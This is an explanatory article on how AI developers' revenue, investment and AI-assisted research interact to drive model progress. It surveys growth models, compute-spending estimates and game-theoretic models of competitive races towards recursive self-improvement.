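# How commercial returns drive new AI models and affect the pace of AI self-improvement

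## How better models, revenue and AI research are connected

AI developers are companies that train leading general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They charge people and businesses to use their models, and they spend this revenue, along with a great deal of investors' money, on building better ones. Since 2025, AI systems have also done a growing share of this work. A better model can therefore speed up the development of its successor, both because customers pay more for it and because it does more of the research. The strength of these two effects is largely an empirical question, and most of the relevant data is internal to the companies.

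### What a new model costs

A model generation is a new flagship model that replaces the developer's previous best one. Building it takes researchers, data and computing power ("compute"). The data include text and code from the web, plus material that developers buy or generate to teach particular skills. Developers use training compute for the final run that produces the model. Before that run, researchers use experimental compute to test ideas on smaller models, generate data and train models that the public never sees. Every answer the finished model gives, to a customer or to one of the developer's own engineers, uses inference compute.

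Final training runs account for a small part of what AI developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went on the final runs of released models. The share was about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. These figures are very uncertain and cover only three companies. They also measure dollars rather than calculations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Still, experiments and other preparatory work made up most of the spending at all three. A new model can therefore cost more to develop than an older one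 even if it needs less training compute. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's estimates, thinks this probably happened with OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with GPT-4.5.

All of this spending comes before the first sale and stays the same however many people use the model. Inference costs rise with every use, and each additional heavy user ties up expensive chips. Ordinary software also costs a lot to write, but one more user of a spreadsheet program costs its maker almost nothing.

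According to figures Epoch AI pieced together from press reports, Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $2.7 billion on inference. That left $1.8 billion, a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40 per cent. Compute for research and training cost $4.1 billion, and staff and everything else cost another $2.9 billion. Sales therefore more than covered the cost of serving customers, but the company lost about $5.2 billion overall and needed funding in advance to cover the loss.

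### The revenue loop

Suppose a developer releases a model that can fix a fault in a large program without help, which its predecessor could not. Customers give it work that they would otherwise have paid a programmer to do or left undone, and revenue rises. Investors see this, expect more revenue, and give the developer money before it has earned it from customers. The developer uses the money to rent or build more compute, hire researchers and buy data, and then trains a better model. That model can do more paid work, so the cycle, called the revenue loop, repeats.

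Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) diagram the same chain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where capabilities raise output, output pays for compute and data, and these raise capabilities. Output can stand for a country's GDP or one company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the effect is under way for a single company. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

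Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets come largely from outside investment and much less from current sales. Investment depends on expectations, so funding can arrive before sales do, and it can dry up while sales are still growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a review of the filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. It had also made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Even a developer whose customers cover its current costs is therefore counting on revenue from models it has yet to build.

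Economists express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that is 1 per cent more capable brings in 0.8 per cent more revenue, that the developer's training compute grows in proportion to revenue, and that each extra 1 per cent of training compute makes the next model 0.5 per cent more capable. The elasticities are then 0.8, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.4, so a 1 per cent gain in this model's capability leads to a 0.4 per cent gain in the next model's, through this route alone. Halving any one elasticity halves the result, so a huge response from customers can still do little for progress if extra compute adds little capability.

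"One per cent more capable" has no natural meaning, so researchers have to pick a scale, usually one built from test scores. The elasticity of any single link depends on that choice. Cunningham and colleagues point out, for the scale they use, that the product of the elasticities around a closed loop does not depend on it, because the effects of the choice on individual links cancel out.

### The research loop

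AI is the product in the revenue loop, but it can also do some of the work of developing new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides model development into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Before 2025, Anthropic's employees used AI mostly by copying short pieces of code from a chatbot. By May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing most of the code that went into its products and systems and could carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person, though people still chose most of the goals.

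Much of this work goes into algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If a more capable model helps researchers find such improvements sooner, the same chips will produce a better model next time, which can find further improvements. This is the research loop, and in principle a developer could run it with no sales and a fixed stock of chips.

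The research loop can also turn faster than the economic one. A developer can use a better training method in its next run, but turning a better model into more compute requires selling it, raising money, ordering chips and finding a site with power for them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one trip around the feedback loop takes its "generation time", and treats it as pivotal but neglected. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic feedback out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

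The two loops depend on the same chips. AI systems that do research run on inference compute, and testing their ideas takes experimental compute. Revenue pays for both, but a chip that is serving a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time, so sales take chips away from current research while funding later research. The research loop also has a commercial motive. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, is the core of the company's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

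### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines could design better machines is much older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. People have debated that claim ever since.

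The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues trace its popularity, and plausibly its origin, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's claim into a question about returns, asking how much more ability results when an AI system uses its abilities to improve AI. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The growth of its reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away. The Chicago reactor ran at 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons were released after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

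Yudkowsky's scenarios differ partly in whether AI progress has to follow a slow, commercial route. In his "fizzle", faster chips accomplish so little more than the last generation that Intel has no good reason to build new factories. In his middle case, which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, AI progress depends mainly on contributions from the whole world economy and speeds up gradually. In the explosion, an AI system improves its own software or gets hold of existing hardware, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories.

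Today "recursive self-improvement" has at least three meanings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the nine economists, has recorded how different people use the phrase. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Elon Musk use it for any feedback from a model's abilities into the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about and trains open models, reserves it for feedback that makes the growth rate itself rise. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said in June 2026 that this had not happened. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found both ends of this range in the work of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version, the autonomous one, from a "prosaic" version in which developers' productivity compounds. People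 who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because it has under the loosest definition but is still a forecast under the strictest.

### Automation without acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase for that reason and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster without any outside growth in staff, compute or other inputs. This differs from automation, in which AI becomes able to make every improvement that human researchers make, at the same cost. Progress might still slow down after automation. They use "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme form of acceleration, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Few people, if any, expect that literally, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching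 infinity in a finite time. Reaching it would require the time around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard to imagine when the loop includes construction.

Good went straight from automation to explosion, but left out a condition. Once AI systems have replaced human researchers, the pace of progress keeps rising only if each round of improvements raises the AI researchers' productivity by more than it raises the difficulty of the next round. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI systems replace every researcher tomorrow and work ten times as fast, so progress jumps. If each round then makes them 10 per cent more productive but makes the next round 20 per cent harder, each round takes about 9 per cent longer than the last. If the two figures are swapped, each round is shorter than the last. Full automation could lead to either outcome. Past experience points towards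 growing difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

Bottlenecks are the other obstacle. If AI did nine-tenths of a job instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Anthropic ran into a mild case when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it. Automating the review as well would remove that limit but expose another, such as the wait for experiments to finish or a shortage of good data. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double its speed on that chip.

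Revenue matters most at this point because a developer can spend it to overcome some of these limits. It also complicates the definition of self-sustaining progress. Progress that depends on buying more compute is not self-sustaining if compute counts as an outside input, but the purchases are part of the loop if better models earn the money for them. Sales revenue might then allow a research loop to accelerate even if it is too weak to do so on its own. Formal growth models give the conditions under which this happens.

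Whether better models, revenue and AI research reinforce one another depends partly on how strong each link is. METR considers the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship. The links through sales and investors are easier to observe, but a rise in revenue after a launch may be due as much to marketing or a rival's temporary problems as to the model.

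The effect on AI research also depends on which capabilities bring in revenue. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities (skill at improving AI methods) from broad ones (skill at the wide range of work that customers pay for). Programming is useful for both, so a developer that trains a model to meet the needs of software companies also gets a better research assistant. Skill at handling insurance claims or comforting worried patients may bring in plenty of money but help AI research only by paying for chips.

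A developer can reinvest only the share of a model's value that it captures. Online experiments cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them. Rivals also take a share. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, which makes it hard for a developer to keep earning from a model for long. If most of a model's cost goes to finding out what works, as Denain and Wu's figures imply, a competitor that learns what works can copy the model for a fraction of the cost. This competition pushes developers to build the next model sooner and leaves them with less money to do it.

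## Growth models in which revenue pays for the next model

Most economic models of AI progress start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. It deals with the stock of ideas, meaning everything people know about how to produce things. The number of new ideas in a year depends on how many researchers there are and on how many ideas already exist. Existing ideas can help, as calculus helped physics, but researchers also tend to find the easy things first. With *A* for the stock of ideas and *L* for the number of researchers, and leaving out a constant, the model is:

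new ideas per year = *L*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ

The exponents *a* and *b* are elasticities. If *b* is 0.5, a 1 per cent larger stock leads to 0.5 per cent more new ideas a year. The growth rate is the number of new ideas divided by the stock, so in this case it falls as the stock gets bigger. It rises with the stock only if *b* is greater than one.

Jones took *b* to be less than one. With a fixed number of researchers, growth then keeps slowing. Steady growth requires a rising number of researchers, and in the long run ideas grow at *a*/(1 − *b*) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones explained technology's long history of exponential growth by arguing that better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers. This feedback loop is slow because it depends on people having children.

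### Adding AI to the model

Cunningham and colleagues replace ideas with algorithmic efficiency and let AI systems work alongside the human researchers. How much the AI systems contribute depends on their capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Algorithmic efficiency therefore affects its own growth in two ways. Through the direct effect, past improvements make the next ones easier or harder to find. Through the research loop, better algorithms also produce a more capable model, which finds more improvements.

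Suppose the research loop has an elasticity of 0.9 from efficiency to capability and 0.6 from capability to improvements per year. Multiplying them, as for the revenue loop, gives a strength of 0.54. The direct effect operates at the same time and adds to this, so if it is 0.3, the total is 0.84. Because the total is below one, improvements grow more slowly than the stock they add to, and progress slows. If it were above one, progress would keep getting faster with the same people and chips.

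The research loop has to make up whatever the direct effect lacks. Here the direct effect is 0.7 short of one, and the loop supplies 0.54, or 77 per cent of that gap.

### Adding revenue

In the models so far, the developer has had a fixed amount of compute. If the developer can spend revenue on more compute, then algorithmic efficiency, data, and compute for training, experiments and inference all grow together. Each can speed up the growth of the others, so whether progress accelerates depends on their combined effect. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition for acceleration to a sum of three terms, and progress accelerates if the sum is greater than one.

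In the table, "response" means elasticity, and "shortfall" means one minus the direct effect of existing algorithms. The numbers in the last column are invented for a case in which capability rises one for one with algorithmic efficiency and with training compute, data don't affect it, and the direct effect of existing algorithms is zero.

| Loop | How to calculate it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
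| Research | research's response to capability × capability's response to algorithmic efficiency ÷ shortfall | 0.6 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.6 |
| Revenue spent on training compute and data | revenue's response to capability × capability's response to training compute and data | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Revenue spent on experimental and inference compute | revenue's response to capability × research's response to this compute × capability's response to algorithmic efficiency ÷ shortfall | 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.15 |
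| Total | | 1.05 |

Without revenue, the total is 0.6 and progress slows. Including revenue raises the total to 1.05, which is enough to keep progress from slowing, even though a model that is 1 per cent more capable brings in only 0.3 per cent more money. With the other numbers unchanged, any revenue increase above about 0.27 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in capability would be enough.

Past the threshold, progress speeds up gradually rather than suddenly. With these numbers, once growth has settled into its long-run pattern, the growth rate doubles each time training compute rises about 16,000-fold. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Starting from that pace, the growth rate would first double in about five years.

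The second term does not involve algorithms. A developer with no new research ideas could still train a bigger model, sell it and buy more compute. If this term alone were greater than one, progress would accelerate. The third term covers revenue spent on research. If customers paid no more for better models, the second and third terms would both be zero, and only the research loop would remain.

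Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition using empirical values, but they list this among their next steps. The condition requires five elasticities that the research loop does not. These measure how output responds to capability, how capability responds to training compute and to data, and how research responds to experimental compute and to inference compute.

### An economy that invests in AI workers

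*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the general theory behind this condition. It models a whole economy in which several sectors do research, including AI software and computer hardware. Ideas get harder to find in every sector, as in Jones's model, but at different rates. The paper calls the sectors an innovation network because progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for instance, can run more AI researchers, who can improve both algorithms and chips.

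This is the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Automation matters in this model because investment can produce AI workers but not people. In an economy without AI, people save part of what they earn and invest it in machines and buildings, which raise output and allow more saving. Each extra machine adds less than the last, so this loop cannot make growth accelerate. AI lets investment replace labour in some tasks, including research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper for general readers, that growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns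 more than a dollar of output.

Whether this is likely depends on the share of income that goes to labour, the degree of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs. The figures for diminishing returns come from published estimates of how research productivity has changed, both in the wider economy and in language models. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is 13 per cent. Growth rises steeply near that threshold, since automating 8 per cent of tasks only doubles the economy's long-run growth rate.

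Thirteen per cent is surprisingly low, and a rough calculation suggests that automating production alone would not be enough. Suppose that a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two-thirds to workers. In a standard growth model, 1 per cent more capital then raises output by about 0.33 per cent. If AI takes over 13 per cent of the workers' tasks, that figure rises to about 0.42 per cent, which is still far below 1 per cent, so the rest of the effect has to come from research. Some of the extra output pays for AI researchers, and their discoveries raise output again. Research on computer hardware is especially valuable because its returns have historically diminished much more slowly than those of other research. Automating a task in hardware research therefore contributes several times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

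Software research has its own feedback loop, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives. If *A* is the amount of AI work a chip can do, the amount of AI research labour is the number of chips multiplied by *A*. Substituting this for *L* in Jones's equation, with the number of chips fixed, gives *A* the exponent *a* + *b*. Software progress can therefore accelerate on the same chips if *a* + *b* is greater than one, even if *b* is well below one. This calculation counts only how many AI researchers a chip can run and ignores any gain in their intelligence, so it may understate what is possible.

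The paper's best-known result comes from a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, simulated output becomes infinite within six years (a "singularity"). In practice, growth would be extraordinarily fast until something outside the model limited it.

The simulation starts with software research fully automated and does not model how long reaching that point would take. Its economic loop depends on the output of the whole economy, only part of which an AI developer receives as revenue. The paper's condition could therefore be met if AI made everyone richer but AI companies earned little, provided that somebody else paid for the chips.

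Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that both the 13 per cent threshold and the six-year result also depend on the assumption that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued in 2026 that if some tasks continue to require humans, adding AI workers elsewhere helps less and less, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could take over new tasks fast enough to keep ahead of this bottleneck, in which case growth could still be explosive. They also say that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity, and they describe their result as a claim about what is possible. One of them, Anton Korinek, did the research at the University of Virginia and has since joined the Anthropic Institute.

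### From revenue to working chips

The three-term condition assumes that 1 per cent more output leads to 1 per cent more spending on new compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues take this assumption from Robert Solow's standard growth model, in which an economy invests a fixed share of what it produces. In the invented example, if spending rose by only 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra output, the two revenue terms would be 0.24 and 0.12, and the total would drop from 1.05 to 0.96.

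A single developer can probably come close to one for one because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, it can order more chips without much effect on their price. But when all the developers order more at once, chips and electricity may become more expensive. Developers can also spend extra revenue on salaries or advertising, or pay it out to shareholders.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models reinvestment more sceptically. Its equation subtracts depreciation and the cost of deploying AI from the return on capital. Reinvestment can then drive runaway growth only if a 1 per cent increase in capital raises the return by more than 1 per cent. This is a demanding requirement for a single feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues' model requires less of each loop, because several weak loops can combine into a strong one.

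Recent spending figures look roughly consistent with the one-for-one assumption. *Measuring the AI Economy*, published by the Bank of Canada, estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 per cent a year (about 2.4-fold) in 2024 and 2025. Developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to the Epoch AI figures that Cunningham and colleagues use. But the spending estimate covers a whole country while the revenue figures cover individual companies, and the comparison does not show that revenue caused the spending. Both might have grown because investors believed AI would soon be worth a great deal.

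That belief matters because outside investors supply so much of the money. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that "output" in the model could stand for a developer's whole budget, including what it raises from investors. The elasticity would then measure how much more a developer can spend when its model improves, whether or not customers have paid for the improvement yet. This fits the industry better but makes the elasticity much less stable. A small advance in capability might bring in an enormous funding round during a boom but nothing after a crash. If it brought in nothing, the developer would have to cut spending even though its models were still improving.

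One can also infer what investors expect from AI from how much they invest. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Wachter calculates that productivity would have to rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 in the near term to justify what companies are spending on AI, assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even. The paper also cites a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. These figures are so far apart that at least one must be very wrong. If investors have overestimated the gain, the revenue loop has depended on investment that customers' payments will never recover, and it could weaken abruptly.

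A developer that has the money for chips still has to wait for them. The growth equations include no delays, so higher output raises investment, and investment raises output, continuously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, describes an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows why delays matter. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. This is possible only if there is no minimum time for designing and manufacturing a chip.

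With such a minimum, growth no longer explodes. If each trip around the loop takes at least a year and raises capability by a fixed percentage, growth ends up exponential, though its rate may be much higher than today's. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while automation shortens the loop, then hold at a high steady rate, and finally level off as AI systems approach some limit. He points out that the length of the loop ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

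Construction delays affect the revenue terms more than the research loop, which can run on chips the developer already has. In the simulation with explosive growth in six years, chipmaking technology would have little time to change fundamentally, so most of the early acceleration would have to come from software and from building more of the existing kinds of hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that compute growth will slow because bigger projects take longer to build.

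The elasticities can also change. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a total above one today doesn't guarantee a total above one next year. Revenue's response to capability could easily change abruptly. A model that gets nine steps of a ten-step job right may be worth little to a customer, while its successor, which finishes the job, is worth a worker's salary. Once AI does that job well everywhere, further improvement may add no revenue from it.

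Training compute and algorithms may also depend on each other in a way that models with constant elasticities don't capture. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress, however good its AI researchers were, and would need revenue to buy more chips. There is some evidence that recent algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because compute has been growing quickly, which gave researchers reason to look for methods that use a lot of it. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for and find methods that use less.

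Constant exponents also rule out the middle case that Ord describes, in which growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. That could happen if, for instance, each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues rose. A few years of accelerating progress would not show which kind of growth was under way.

### Running out of money

Spending on AI compute cannot keep growing 2.4-fold a year for long unless the economy grows much faster too. If spending started at 1 per cent of GDP and GDP stayed constant, it would equal all of GDP in a little over five years. Well before then, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy.

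Cunningham and colleagues call this problem running "out of GDP", after a forthcoming paper by Basil Halperin, who also co-wrote the paper on explosive growth. The two arguments are closer than they sound. If AI raises output quickly enough, each round of investment pays for a larger one; otherwise, the cost of the next model eventually exceeds what anyone can spend on it.

Funding for training could run short long before GDP becomes the limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, the largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The report describes the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI as a bet on uncertain returns, since many businesses were struggling to adopt AI successfully. If the revenue did not come, companies might cut investment sharply,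 and training compute could no longer grow fivefold a year. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation, but with experimental compute in place of researchers. Since ideas get harder to find, algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

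Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use essentially the same training methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing models within a family shows the effect of compute alone. The growth model implies that a 1 per cent increase in compute should lengthen the time horizon by a fixed percentage at every scale. This was roughly true over a 10,000-fold range of compute, with some levelling off among the largest models. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families.

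One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported in the press in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had kept growing at its earlier rate. For systems that succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

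When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers' contributions to the model, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, instead of 50. But if the benefit of extra compute shrinks at larger scales, as the levelling off might suggest, systems that can do week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. All of these dates involve a long extrapolation, since the tasks in METR's tests go up to only 16 hours, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes.

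This forecast slows because of one company's spending plans, which may change, so it is not evidence that the money will run out. It does show how much progress would depend on that money if compute were the only input that mattered to research. The research loop in the three-term condition would then be zero, and progress could sustain its own acceleration only through revenue. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If spending follows revenue one for one, a 1 per cent longer time horizon would therefore have to bring in more than 1 per cent more revenue for the acceleration to sustain itself.

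One objection is that AI systems may speed up research even when compute is scarce. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that this can't happen, and they acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. If AI systems can find better algorithms using the chips a developer already owns, a shortage of money slows progress but doesn't stop it, and progress might still accelerate. Anyone who expects a lack of funding to stop progress must therefore also believe that research needs ever more compute.

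Cheaper chips are a weaker reply. They let a developer do more with a fixed budget, but Whitfill and colleagues already assume that computation per dollar will keep rising at its past rate, and they still find long delays. Faster economic growth would help more, because it would raise the limit on spending itself. Davidson and colleagues show how this could happen, but developers have to pay for the models that would transform the economy before that transformation happens. Investors can cover the gap if they are confident enough, so the outcome depends heavily on their patience.

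If revenue stops keeping up with costs, the leading developers will be affected first, since they spend the most. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that their lead in compute over developers with small budgets can keep growing exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost. Otherwise the lead may shrink. Customers would then have less reason to pay extra for the most expensive model, and its developer would find it even harder to afford the next one.

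## Models of competition between AI developers

A developer that wants to make a profit has to compare what it would earn with a new AI model and what it would earn without it. Its earnings without the new model depend mostly on its rivals. Growth models leave out this comparison and assume that a developer with money will spend it on a better model.

### Replacing a product that still sells

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because the monopolist's new product mostly takes customers from its old one. The monopolist gains only the difference between the new product's profits and the old one's, while everything the newcomer earns is extra because it has no sales to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect.

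Suppose a developer earns 10 a quarter from its current model, after the cost of serving customers. A new model would cost 12 to build, earn 14 a quarter and go out of date after two quarters. The table shows what different firms would earn over those two quarters.

| Firm | Without the new model | With it | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 20 | 28 | 8 | −4 |
| Firm that would otherwise lose its whole market | 0 | 28 | 28 | 16 |
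| The same firm, if a rival matches the model at once and each then earns 5 a quarter | 0 | 10 | 10 | −2 |

The monopolist waits, even though customers would pay more for the new model, while the threatened firm builds the same model at the same cost. If a rival matches the new model at once, neither firm recovers its cost, so a firm certain of this would not build.

Even a short lead changes the result. If the rival needs a quarter to catch up, the leader earns 14 and then 5, for a total of 19, or 7 more than it spent. The rival has only one quarter left to earn 5, so it will catch up only if copying costs less than 5.

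The threatened firm's incentive to build can be much larger than the benefit to the industry. When a newcomer takes the whole market, 20 of the 28 it earns would have gone to the old firm. The industry earns only 8 more than before, and the newcomer spent 12 to achieve that. This effect, called business stealing, can lead firms to do more research than is worthwhile, although customers may value the new model at more than they pay for it.

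In 1992, the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a growth model with business stealing, in which each innovation destroys the profits from the previous one. Joseph Schumpeter had called this process creative destruction. In the simplest version of the model, only outsiders do research, because the incumbent gains too little from replacing its own innovation. Research can be too fast because of business stealing, or too slow because inventors earn nothing from the help they give to later inventors.

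Aghion and Howitt also showed that firms do less research now if they expect a lot of research later, because a new product will then earn money for less time. AI that speeds up research could have this effect. If the new model in the example lasted one quarter instead of two, the threatened firm would gain only 14, barely more than the cost. Faster research therefore weakens the commercial incentive to build new models unless it also makes each generation cheaper to build.

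Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. They explain this by the technological gap between rivals. When two firms are level, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a lot to gain from pulling ahead. A firm that is behind has less to gain, because catching up would only bring it into the same fierce competition. As competition increases, more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation falls.

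The leading AI developers are close enough that competition probably pushes them to build new models, though it may discourage a company with a much smaller budget. But the evidence comes from British firms' patents and may not apply as well to AI, where a follower can often learn a good deal from the leader's product. In an earlier version of the study, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2002) also predicted that firms may innovate more under pressure from debt, especially if competition is weak. Developers' long-term compute commitments could have a similar effect, since the payments are due whether or not customers arrive.

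### Races for a decisive lead

A firm that falls behind in an ordinary market can recover with its next product, but in a race for a decisive lead it may not get another chance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of precautions. Otherwise, it causes a disaster in which every team loses everything.

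If a team wins without causing a disaster, it gets a utility of 1, and each losing team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between teams. If enmity is zero, teams don't care who wins and don't cut corners on safety. If it is one, losing is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures the size of the prize, or how much better it is for a team to win than for a rival to succeed.

If the teams know one another's skill, the leader takes just enough risk to make it pointless for the runner-up to compete. The leader's level of precautions equals its lead in skill divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of one, it takes 30 per cent of full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise precautions to 60 per cent.

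Knowledge of the teams' skill makes this race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of one, and skill ranges from 0 to 2, so that it can matter twice as much as precautions. The paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, even its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. It rises to 42 per cent if they also know each other's, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions too. With five teams, the risk is at least 60 per cent in all three cases.

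These teams choose only their precautions. They don't decide how much to spend, earn anything along the way or respond to rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, a larger share goes to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms compete. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists teach, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms spend some of them on safety. More revenue could therefore speed up AI and, in a concentrated industry, also make it safer.

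Above a critical market size, the firms in this model race even though they expect powerful AI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a simpler game to show when this reasoning holds. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the party that starts and causes expected damage of *r* to both. If both start and the risks add up, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is 0.75, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by starting whatever the other does, but both then end up with −0.5 instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. When *r* is 0.25, both gain if both start. When *r* is 1.5, starting harms even the party that starts, so neither has a reason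 to do it.

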